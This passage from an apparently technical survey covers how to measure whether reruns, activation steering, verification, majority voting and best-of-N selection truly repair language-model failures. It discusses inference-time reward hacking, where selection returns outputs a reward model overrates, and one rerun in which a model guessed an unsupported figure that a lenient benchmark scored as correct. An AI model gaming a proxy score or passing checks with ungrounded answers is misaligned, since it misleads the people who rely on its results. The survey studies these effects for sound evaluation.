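Luck also affects the result when a tester tries several repairs and keeps the one that scored best, because that score is partly due to lucky draws. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) therefore calculates the net gain of a selected repair from runs that were not used to select it.

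### What plain reruns achieve

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared several repair methods with a plain rerun. They ran three multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a job, once each on 200 web tasks. This gave 536 failed runs with complete logs.

Three of the methods restart the task, with up to three attempts. The first is the plain rerun. In the second, the system first reviews its own failed answer, and in the third, a separate critic agent reviews the answer and gives advice. The remaining methods resume a run partway through. Replay software feeds the system its recorded model and tool responses up to a chosen step, then lets it continue live, so a success cannot come from the earlier steps turning out better by chance. The targeted version looks for a step with visible symptoms of failure, such as an unsupported claim, and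 adds an instruction to address them.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Self-review, then rerun | up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Critic's advice, then rerun | up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Resume from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Resume from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Resume from a suspicious step, with a targeted instruction | 1 | 20.15% |

Without the plain rerun in the first row, a tester might have credited self-review and critique with repairing about 4% of failures, when both did worse than starting again. With a single attempt, the targeted method repaired nearly three times as many failures as the plain rerun, and the random-step control shows that resuming partway through does not explain the difference. Luan and colleagues tested the choice of step and the instruction together, so the contribution of each is unknown. The comparison covers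 only failed runs, so it does not measure how often the targeted method breaks correct outputs.

They reran 54 successful runs three times each with nothing changed. Even at temperature zero, 85 of the 162 attempts failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. On average, a rerun lost about 28 of the 54 successes. The plain rerun fixed 37 failures within three attempts, which suggests between 12 and 37 fixes per attempt. Gains and losses were therefore roughly equal, as they should be when only chance differs between runs.

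A rerun can also pass for the wrong reason. One task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages the system retrieved lacked the data. After self-review or critique, the system replied that it could not determine the rate. In the plain rerun, it answered 30% and said it was relying on general historical patterns. The benchmark scored this answer as correct.

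*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) tested a repair method on 1,068 school-level maths problems that LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small and by now weak model, had failed. The method diagnosed each failure from the equations in the model's working and used the diagnosis to choose worked examples for a second attempt. It recovered 18.5% of the failures, compared with 15.1% for a retry without the diagnosis. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.010), but the diagnosis accounts for only 3.4 of the 18.5 percentage points.

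On a separate test of 1,319 problems, Hegde's system retried the 540 answers that a detector had flagged as probably wrong. It fixed 58 of the 473 that were wrong and broke 50 of the 67 that were right, a net gain of eight. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, uses only the fixed and broken outputs to test whether fixes and breaks were equally likely. A split of 58 to 50 could easily occur if they were (p = 0.50). Eight fixes and no breaks would give the same net gain with a p-value of 0.008, so heavy breakage makes a small improvement harder to establish.

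A resampling control can also show which failures an intervention fixes. In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2025) gave small models written guidance with three parts: background knowledge, a procedure and a list of common mistakes. They subtracted the share of failures that three fresh samples fixed without guidance from the share that each part fixed. Only the background knowledge helped with questions that a model got wrong on every attempt. The procedure and the list of mistakes helped only where the model's answers already varied between options. Guidance chosen at random from the same collection lowered average accuracy on medical exam questions by two points, so extra text alone does not explain the gain.

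Any second pass breaks some outputs that were already correct, so those outputs need their own control too. Reitich asked a model to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. Revision alone broke 28. When the model also received material written by another model, it broke 100, so the material caused roughly 72 more failures. Because the experiment included only working programs, it cannot show how many broken ones the same material would have fixed.

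An intervention may disturb answers whether they are right or wrong. *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (2026) tested methods that intervene at a chosen sentence in a model's context. On medical exam questions, interventions corrected wrong answers at 55% of sentence positions and broke right answers at 57%. Each figure counts only contexts where intervening at one or more positions changed the answer in that direction, so these are not fix and break rates. Still, one would expect the two figures to be close if the interventions carry little information about which answers are wrong.

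### Trading one error for another

In Luan and colleagues' plain reruns, the original failure came back only 68% of the time, but most of the other reruns failed in a different way and very few succeeded. When an output can be wrong in more than one way, a test has to record both whether the output changed and whether the new one is correct or fails differently.

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) presents SAKIKO, a procedure for doing this with activation steering. It applies when a tool-using model decides whether to call a tool, ask the user for more information, answer directly, or decline. SAKIKO uses training data to find the model's common confusions, such as calling a tool when it should have declined. For each confusion, it builds a steering vector and trains a simple classifier, the router, to recognise the confusion from the model's activations. When the router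 flags a new request, the system processes the request again with the vector added.

Each decision that the router touches then falls into one of five classes. On the test set, the model Phi-3.5-mini gave these counts:

| Before steering | After steering | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct action | 107 |
| Wrong | A different wrong action | 46 |
| Wrong | The same wrong action | 47 |
| Correct | Still correct | 41 |
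| Correct | Wrong | 52 |

The net gain is 107 − 52 = 55 decisions, or ten points of accuracy on 548 requests. This total doesn't show that steering broke 52 of the 93 correct decisions it touched, or that 46 of the 153 errors it changed became other errors. Steering broke correct decisions at a slightly higher rate (56%) than it fixed wrong ones (54%). Accuracy still rose because the router had fired on about twice as many wrong decisions as right ones. At these rates, steering would start to lower accuracy once about half of the decisions it touched were correct.

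The 52 breaks are 19.7% of the 264 decisions that were correct before steering. This rate measures the effect on the whole system, but it includes many decisions that steering could not have broken, because the router did not fire on most of the 264. Dividing the breaks by only the correct decisions on which the router fired gives a higher rate, which measures how often steering breaks a correct decision when it is applied.

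Li and Li also tested whether the vector's direction mattered, since a model that overuses one action might gain from almost any push away from it. On Phi-3.5-mini, a random vector of the same size and the steering vector with its sign reversed each gave a net gain of 14. About a quarter of the steering vector's gain of 55 was therefore available without knowing the right direction. In three other models, Li and Li fixed every setting in advance and compared the steering vector with 59 random ones. It beat all 59 in each model, which gives a p-value of 1/60, the lowest this test can produce. On Qwen3-8B, it corrected 38 errors, and the best random vector corrected eight.

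Two models failed the control. On Llama-3.1-8B, 5 of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the real one. On Mistral-7B, the real vector gained 12 decisions, which would have looked like a modest success without the control, but its reverse gained 19 and random vectors gained 29 on average.

Random vectors may be too weak a baseline, however, because they are unrelated to the data used to build the steering vector. *SteerCheck* (2026) also considers a stricter baseline, a vector built in the same way from the same data but with randomly flipped signs, and measures how much of the target direction this vector retains.

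In SAKIKO, a repair counts only if the results meet ten conditions set beforehand, including lower confidence limits on how often a wrong action, once changed, becomes the correct one. Of the three models with fixed settings, only Qwen3-8B passed. Steering broke none of its correct decisions, but the router fired on only six of them, and zero breaks in six is compatible with a true break rate of up to 39%. The pass is therefore weak evidence that correct decisions are safe when the router fires.

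The type of failure can also change. In *ArrivalBench* (Kothari, 2026), agents write programs that update a database as batches of records arrive. The benchmark then delivers the same records late, twice, out of order or after a crash, and compares the final database with a correct one. A program can fail by crashing, which someone notices at once, or by producing a wrong table, which may go unnoticed for months.

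Adding a paragraph to the prompt warning that records might arrive in these ways cut Claude Sonnet 5's silent failures from 48.2% to 10.5%. But crashes rose from 9% to 37%, so total failures fell only from 51% to 44%. (The silent failure rate excludes programs that crashed, so the figures do not add up exactly.) After the warning, most of the generated programs declared that each record must be unique, which made the database stop with an error when a duplicate arrived. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a company's revenue figures, since a crash is better than a wrong total that nobody questions, but it may not be for a service that has to stay up.

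The same warning repaired the outputs of the stronger models, reducing silent failures from 16.7% to zero for Claude Opus 5 and from 7.0% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol. With 40 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 7.5%, by the rule of three. Recording only silent failures would have shown a large improvement for all three models and hidden the fact that one model's wrong tables had mostly been replaced by crashes.

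Kothari found the same trade-off between crashes and silent failures when comparing individual programs in a further test of Sonnet 5 with a different prompt. Of 200 programs, 67 contained a check for duplicates within a batch. When duplicates arrived, 40.3% of these 67 crashed and none silently produced a wrong table. Of the 133 programs without the check, none crashed, but 72.2% silently produced a wrong table.

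### Inputs that steering moves the wrong way

Activation steering often has a positive effect on average but the opposite effect on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, using 40 sets of two-option questions about traits such as a willingness to accept correction. For each question, they steered the model at seven strengths and measured whether its preference for the answer showing the trait rose or fell. In several sets, it fell for almost half the questions.

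Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, followed this up on 36 such sets with Llama2-7B-Chat. They measured the effect of steering using logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. For each question, they took the logit of the answer showing the trait minus that of the other answer, and recorded how steering changed the difference. They built the vectors from seven prompt formats. Every format had a positive average effect, but 29% to 43% of the samples moved in the opposite direction, depending on the format. The share for individual question sets ranged from 3% to 50%.

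These percentages count every question that moves the wrong way, including many whose shifts are too small to change which answer the model prefers, so they are not break rates. Luck in sampling can't explain the shifts, because Braun and colleagues read the logits directly and drew no tokens. Measuring the same question again would give practically the same shift. Redrawing the output therefore does not remove the shift for an input that steering pushes the wrong way.

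Part of the effect may come from the answer's letter rather than the intended trait. Tan and colleagues balanced their training data so that the answer showing the trait was option A as often as option B. Steering still worked better when that answer had a particular letter, and which letter worked better varied between question sets. An average over both letters would hide this difference.

Testers can partly predict how well steering will work. Braun and colleagues found that steering had a larger effect and moved fewer inputs the wrong way when the activation differences they averaged into a vector pointed in similar directions. Clear separation between activations with and without the trait also predicted better results. In a longer study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to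 represent a behaviour. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) examines similar predictors. Braun's predictors help a tester decide which behaviours are worth steering, but they apply to a whole question set and don't identify which inputs will go wrong.

Increasing the steering strength does not reliably repair outputs. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A multiplier of 8 shifted the logits for almost all of those prompts, but the resulting text was often incoherent or off-topic.

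## Drawing more samples: checking and voting

Rerunning a model turns some failures into successes by chance, and about as many successes into failures. Repeated sampling is meant to keep the gains and avoid the losses by returning only an output that passes a check or wins a vote. Its effect on the worst outcomes depends on how often the model succeeds on each prompt and how reliably the check or vote selects a successful output.

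### Retrying with a perfect check

Let $p$ be the chance that one draw on a given prompt succeeds (the $\rho$ of the earlier formulas). If the draws are independent and the check is always right, the system succeeds on that prompt with probability $1 - (1-p)^N$, the pass@N defined earlier. Four draws therefore cut an average failure rate of 10% to 0.01% if every prompt fails on 10% of draws, but leave it at 10% if a tenth of the prompts always fail and the rest never do.

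Real models fall somewhere in between, and applying the formula to an average success rate overstates their results, as it did for the Chinese-chess endgames. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 competition problems from MATH. The model solves 27% of them on an average attempt. If every problem had that success rate, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them at least once. Using each problem's measured success rate gives only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

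These nearly hopeless prompts also determine how fast the remaining failures disappear. If every prompt has a 10% failure rate, each extra draw removes 90% of the remaining failures. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analyze the case where success rates vary between prompts according to a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. The share of prompts still unsolved after $N$ draws then shrinks roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is small when many prompts have success rates close to zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, each halving of the remaining failures takes four times as many draws.

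Slow gains can add up over many samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, another name for a benchmark's pass@N. Llama-3-8B-Instruct eventually reached 98.44% coverage on the MATH problems, so most of the 44 difficult ones were solvable with enough samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a model that fixed 15.9% in one attempt fixed 56% within 250. By contrast, the small Pythia models solved no programming-contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

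Adding a second model has limited benefit because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems. Splitting the draws between them added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the five it would have added if their failures were independent. A public benchmark of 500 software bugs includes 26 that none of the 175 software agents submitted by developers had fixed.

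### Retrying speech recordings

The transcript check used by Asaria and colleagues is fairly close to perfect. A recording counts as a catastrophic failure if it contains fewer than 25 speech tokens (the units of sound that the model generates), if its transcript has at most one word, or if its word error rate is above 0.5. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the text. The system returns whichever of the $N$ recordings has the lowest error rate, so a prompt fails only if all $N$ recordings fail.

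The researchers tested four open models on 120 sentences from LibriSpeech, a corpus of English read aloud. They also tested their main model, Llasa-1B, on 26 hard prompts, including long sentences and tongue-twisters.

| Model and prompts | 1 attempt | Best of 2 | Best of 3 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llasa-1B, hard prompts | 26.9% | 15.4% | 3.8% | none observed |
| Llasa-1B, LibriSpeech | 5.8% | none observed | none observed | not run |
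| Orpheus-3B, LibriSpeech | 0.8% | none observed | none observed | not run |
| CSM-1B, LibriSpeech | 1.7% | none observed | none observed | not run |
| Llasa-3B, LibriSpeech | 10.8% | 4.2% | 3.3% | not run |

For the hard prompts at four attempts, Asaria and colleagues give an upper bound of 1.9% on the failure rate, using the rule of three with 156 recordings (26 prompts, six recordings each). That bound looks too low because the three nonzero rates in the top row are exactly 7, 4 and 1 out of 26, so they seem to count prompts. Six recordings of a prompt also provide only one full set of four. With 26 prompts, the upper bound is about 11%. By the same reasoning, the bound for the models with no observed failures on LibriSpeech is about 2.5% instead of the published 0.8%. The drop from 26.9% is still large, but the test is too small to show that failures on hard prompts have become rare.

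Llasa-3B's results are an example of systematic failure. If its 10.8% failure rate applied equally to every sentence, about 0.13% of sentences would fail three times in a row, but 3.3% did (four of the 120). One possible cause is that the researchers set a shorter length limit for this model's recordings, which could cut off the same long sentences at every attempt.

The researchers tested the rare words mentioned earlier separately from the hard set. For most of those prompts, the model never produced a faithful recording, so there was none to select. Asaria and colleagues also tried to avoid drawing $N$ recordings by retraining the model on its own best ones. In a larger evaluation of the hard prompts, this cut failures on single attempts from 19.9% to between 8% and 10%, but it did not solve the problem with rare words either.

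The check uses the reference text, the words the model was supposed to say. Asaria and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on what a deployed system would achieve. However, a speech service normally has the text it is reading out, so this part of the method is realistic. A more serious concern is that the same software picks the recording and decides whether it failed. If the software wrongly accepts a garbled recording, the system returns it and the study counts it as a success. The researchers did not test how often the software errs on recordings of real speakers.

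The rule is also lenient, because a recording can pass with half its words wrong. A dosage instruction that says "fifty" instead of "fifteen" would not count as a failure. The researchers excluded numbers and dates because the software might write "15" where the text has "fifteen", and such differences obscured the real errors. The study therefore supports retrying to fix silence, early stops and looping, but doesn't show that retrying prevents small errors that matter.

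### Checks that accept wrong answers

Most checks sometimes accept a wrong answer. Suppose a system keeps drawing until the check accepts something, and the check passes every correct answer and a share $f$ of wrong ones. On each draw, the chance of a correct answer that passes is $p$, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is $(1-p)f$. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is therefore

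$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

The number of retries does not appear in this formula, so more retries do not make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. They only make the system more likely to return one. With $f = 0.1$, accepted answers are correct 91% of the time on a prompt with $p = 0.5$, but only 53% of the time on a prompt with $p = 0.1$.

The table shows results for the harder of these prompts ($p = 0.1$, $f = 0.1$) as the number of allowed draws increases. The system returns the first answer the check accepts, or nothing if the check rejects them all.

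| Draws allowed | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer | Returns nothing | Correct with a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 81% | 10% |
| 4 | 30% | 27% | 43% | 34% |
| 10 | 46% | 42% | 12% | 65% |
| 50 | 53% | 47% | 0% | 99% |

With a few draws, the imperfect check does almost as well as a perfect one, so a small test can make it look harmless. By 50 draws, the system returns a wrong answer about five times as often as with a single draw. Whether 50 draws are an improvement over one depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

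Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this limit on programming tasks. They accepted a program if it passed the tests that come with each task in two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. To find out which accepted programs were correct, they ran the much larger test sets that other researchers had since written for the same tasks. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

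The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. If a weak model's accepted programs are correct less often than a strong model's single attempts, the weak model can't catch up by making more attempts. Several of the models tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o, then a leading model. The wrong programs that passed the lenient check were also less readable and followed naming instructions less well.

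Iyengar repeated the HumanEval comparison with 17 models and found what looks like the opposite. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The two findings are compatible because Iyengar reports $f$, the share of wrong answers that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues report the share of passing answers that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes far fewer of them. If the weak model solved 10% of tasks and the strong one 90%, the formula would put the accuracy of accepted programs at 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. Since $f$ depends on the model, a tester who switches models has to measure it again.

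The accuracy of accepted answers stays the same from one attempt to the next on a single prompt, but it falls across a mixture of prompts, because easy prompts usually get an accepted answer within a draw or two and later acceptances come mostly from hard ones. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, observed this drop while collecting solutions to maths problems as training data. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get a solution past an automatic check, and had human experts re-examine a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% of the solutions wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight. Many such false acceptances are lucky guesses, with the right final answer but faulty reasoning. Two language models that re-examined the solutions found only a quarter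 to a half as many errors as the experts did, so a tester who relied on them would have greatly overestimated the check's accuracy.

Because of this decline, there can be a best number of attempts even if computation is free. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses two and no answer scores zero. Accepting an answer then raises the expected score only if the answer is correct more than two thirds of the time. With $f = 0.1$, accepted answers are correct 91% of the time for prompts with $p = 0.5$, but only 53% of the time for prompts with $p = 0.1$. In an even mixture of the two, the first three draws raise the expected score and the fourth lowers it, because by then most of the easier prompts already have an answer. Stroebl and colleagues did a similar calculation with real samples from four models. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a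 correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models. With a large enough penalty, it was zero. For some models, the share of wrong programs rose only slowly with the number of attempts, and many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was smaller. The researchers could not explain why these models differed.

Checks also reject correct answers. If only a share $\tau$ of correct answers pass, $\tau p$ replaces $p$ in both places in the formula above, which lowers the limit. The loss is most noticeable when there are few attempts. Iyengar describes an agent that fixed 32.5% of software bugs with one attempt each. Submitting only the patches that a language model rated at least 50% likely to be correct reduced this to 25.1%, because the filter discarded good patches and the agent had no second attempt. Filtering began to help at two attempts, with a lenient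 threshold, and a stricter threshold worked best with four or more.

Combining verdicts from several judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar had eight language models judge answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single verdict. It also accepted slightly more of the correct answers, and final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised final accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates per question. Extra verdicts make the accepted answers more accurate when they increase the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct answers to the rate for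 wrong ones. A tester can measure both rates, with and without the extra verdicts, on a small labelled sample.

### Majority voting

Voting relies on the right answer being the most popular one. Take a question with two possible answers, where each sample is right with probability $p$. The majority of 11 independent samples is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k} p^k (1-p)^{11-k}$$

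For $p = 0.7$ this is about 92%, and for $p = 0.3$ it is about 8%. In a benchmark with 70 questions of the first kind and 30 of the second, the results are:

| Questions | One sample | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 easier questions ($p = 0.7$) | 70% | 92% |
| 30 harder questions ($p = 0.3$) | 30% | 8% |
| All 100 | 58% | 67% |

Voting raises average accuracy by nine points but worsens the tail, if the tail is the 30% of questions on which the model does worst. It adds 22 points on each easier question and takes 22 points off each harder one, which removes most of the little success the model had on the harder questions. The average improves only because there are more easier questions. With more votes, the average would approach 70% and accuracy on the harder questions would approach zero.

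Voting also makes outputs more consistent, which turns stochastic failures into systematic ones on the harder questions. Without voting, a user who asks one of these questions several times sometimes gets the right answer and may notice that the answers disagree. With voting, the user gets the same wrong answer nearly every time.

Bahuguna found this pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on graduate-level science questions. Llama-3-8B showed it too. Its average accuracy rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it did worse on 65.7% of the questions. Llama's result is weaker evidence because random guessing scores 25% on these questions. Bahuguna developed the hypothesis on 47 of the questions and fixed a threshold before analysing the other 151. Of those 151, Qwen did worse on 60.3% and Llama on 65.6%.

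These percentages include some very small losses. The vote uses all 64 samples for a question, so its result is either right or wrong, and a question counts as harmed whenever the most common answer is wrong and at least one sample was right. If only one sample was right, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer from 1.6% to zero. For Qwen, the largest loss was 47 points and the largest gain was 66. A tester would want the distribution of losses as well as the count, which shows how widespread the harm is.

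Agreement among samples was a poor guide to correctness. Even when at least three quarters of the samples agreed, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Bahuguna tested a rule that draws eight samples, accepts their leading answer if at least six agree, and otherwise takes a full vote over 64. For Qwen, the rule saved about a third of the samples but did not improve accuracy, scoring 36.8% compared with 36.9% for always voting over 64.

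The model's own confidence didn't help either. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen preferred its chosen letter to the other options when it answered. Qwen was extremely confident even in samples that disagreed with the majority, with typical odds of hundreds of millions to one. Across the whole benchmark, it was slightly more confident in correct samples than in wrong ones. But there was no detectable difference among samples for the same question, which is the comparison that matters for voting. Bahuguna interprets this to mean that the model has already settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning and is only restating it when it gives the final letter.

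Both of Bahuguna's models are small and do not produce long reasoning before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of reasoning on two sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without it using the same weights. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark, and matching wrong answers are harder to outvote. On the science questions that Bahuguna used, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model.

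However, reasoning also reduced the share of questions with fewer than half of the samples correct, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. On those questions, voting gave the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for models without reasoning, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). A better model thus leaves fewer questions that voting can harm, but voting may be less likely to answer the remaining ones correctly.

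Althoubi also tried giving more weight to votes that looked more reliable, using signals such as the length of the reasoning and the probability of the answer. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote almost always picked the same answer as the majority vote. These tests used eight samples per question, and weighting might help with more.

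Stronger models make confident mistakes too. Bahuguna cites other researchers' work on financial questions, which found that in 60% of their errors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave largely the same answer to different wordings of the question. The models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, so consistent answers were usually right, but checking for consistency would have missed most of the errors.

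### Why more votes stop helping

As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. However many samples are drawn, the vote's accuracy cannot exceed the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, or most common value.

Bay and Yearick measured this gap by sampling 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. Coverage reached 88%, but voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. For 43% of the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once but voting did not select it. Brown and colleagues had found the same gap in 2024. When they increased the number of samples from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the best method they tried for choosing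 an answer, by voting or by a learned score, rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

The two-answer example above is harder for voting than most real questions. When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. Bay and Yearick's small model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, yet voting got 45% right. Voting is therefore most dangerous when many wrong samples give the same answer, as can happen on multiple-choice questions with a tempting wrong option or on any problem with a common mistake.

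A different limit applies to samples that are correlated. If the correctness of any two samples has correlation $r$, then $n$ of them carry as much information about average accuracy as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches $1/r$, which Bay and Yearick call the correlation ceiling. They estimated $r$ to be between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama-3 models on two maths benchmarks, so 10,000 samples per problem were equivalent to about two independent ones. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 128 MATH problems, 1.28 million samples measured the model's average accuracy on such problems about as precisely as single attempts at 270 different problems would have.

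This correlation comes from differences in difficulty between problems. It limits how well a benchmark can measure average accuracy, as described earlier, but it does not limit voting, because draws on the same problem are close to independent. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions with the small Llama model and estimated the remaining correlation at 0.0007. The vote stalled at 45% because of which answers the model favoured, so making the draws more independent would not have changed the result.

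Correlation does limit a vote between different models, because their errors overlap. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement in which the errors of nine models acting as judges had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula, their nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the same issue by asking why the samples in a wrong vote agree so much. They used other runs of each question to estimate how often a model gives each wrong answer, then simulated votes by drawing every sample independently at those frequencies. For five open models on two benchmarks, the simulation reproduced practically all of the observed agreement, so a fixed leaning towards a particular wrong answer is enough to explain it. This fits the near-zero correlation between draws. For GPT-4.1, the simulation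 accounted for 81% to 93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions and 59% to 78% on competition maths. The GPT-4.1 data came from a different test procedure, which may explain the lower figures instead of the model itself.

A tester can diagnose a failed question by looking at all the answers the model gave to it. If the right answer is missing from a large sample, neither voting on those samples nor checking them can recover it. If it is present but outnumbered, a good check could find it, but more votes will not help. If it leads by a small margin, more votes should help.

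### Overriding the vote

Since the vote cannot correct a popular mistake, some systems look for other evidence and replace the winning answer when that evidence is strong enough. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* tests this with three open reasoning models on 150 competition maths questions. Before any override, the majority vote over 16 samples from each model was right 78.4% of the time on average. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples in only 43% of cases. Even a perfect method of choosing among the existing samples would therefore have left more than half of the errors, and correcting those requires new answers.

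The study generated eight new answers per question and replaced the answer chosen by vote if enough of them agreed on a different one. The new answers came from more reasoning by the same model, programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, or reasoning by another model.

More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the outcome. When at least five of the eight new answers had to agree, they overrode 4.5% of wrong votes. In most of the other cases the new answers were split, and in nearly a third they confirmed the mistake. This is expected if the new samples come from the same distribution as the old ones.

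Programs did better. When five of eight had to agree, they fixed 2.81 answers per hundred questions and broke 0.67. Requiring six reduced the fixes only to 2.59 and eliminated the breaks, so accuracy rose by 2.59 points. A control experiment with one of the models suggests that running the programs matters. When the model predicted the programs' output instead, its predictions never agreed often enough to override a vote, whereas running the same programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points. But the overrides in that control involved only five different questions, and a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem.

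A stricter rule makes fewer changes, which can be mistaken for greater reliability. With a more accurate model supplying the new answers, 84% of overrides were fixes when seven of eight answers had to agree, but 54% were when all eight had to. The unanimous overrides came from five questions, so the drop may be due to chance. With so few overrides, finding no breaks at a strict setting is also weak evidence that the setting is safe.

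Help from another model produced the largest gains, but it was also the clearest example of a misleading baseline, because the gains were measured against the weaker model alone. When Qwen3-30B supplied the new answers for a smaller model, R1-8B, five-of-eight agreement raised accuracy by 14 points, from 69.6% to 83.6%. Qwen3-30B voting on its own with the same eight answers scored 84.0%, so the smaller model's 16 samples had used extra compute without improving accuracy. No pairing showed a clear advantage over its better model alone.

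## Choosing outputs by a learned score

Many tasks, such as writing essays or giving advice, have no reference answer or test for checking outputs. To use best-of-N on these tasks, developers train a reward model, usually on people's choices between pairs of outputs, and treat its score as a proxy reward. As N grows, the score of the returned output keeps rising, but its true quality often rises at first and then falls, because a larger search finds more of the outputs that the reward model overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

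### High scores for bad outputs

Best-of-N selects from the upper tail of the proxy scores, while failures lie in the lower tail of true quality. If the reward model gives a failure a low score, selection removes it. The dangerous failures are the few with very high scores, which lie in both tails. Suppose a model's outputs on one prompt fall into four groups:

| Output | Share of draws | Proxy score | True quality |
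|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious failure | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary | 55% | 5 | 60 |
| Good | 38% | 7 | 80 |
| High-scoring failure | 2% | 9 | 0 |

Suppose each draw has a 2% chance of being a high-scoring failure. Best-of-N returns such a failure whenever it draws at least one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^N$. It returns an obvious failure only if all N draws are obvious failures.

| N | Average proxy score | Average true quality | High-scoring failures returned | All failures returned |
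|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.64 | 63.4 | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 6.35 | 69.5 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 6.90 | 71.2 | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 7.26 | 67.7 | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 16 | 7.55 | 57.9 | 27.6% | 27.6% |
| 64 | 8.45 | 22.0 | 72.6% | 72.6% |

Average quality peaks at N = 4, but the failure rate is lowest at N = 2. Compared with no selection, a developer who chose N to maximize average quality would gain 7.8 points but get slightly more failures.

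Retrying until an output passes an imperfect pass/fail check leaves the accuracy of accepted answers to a given prompt unchanged, whereas best-of-N selection favors higher-scoring outputs as N grows. This can make an occasional failure nearly systematic. If a single draw has a 1-in-50 chance of producing a failure that outscores every acceptable output, best-of-64 returns such a failure almost three times in four.

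### How far selection moves the outputs

Researchers usually measure the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. This is the logarithm of how many times likelier an output has become, averaged over the outputs that the new procedure returns. To calculate it for best-of-N, replace each proxy score by its rank $u$ among all the model's outputs, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank, and the highest of N draws has density $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

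$$\text{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,E[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

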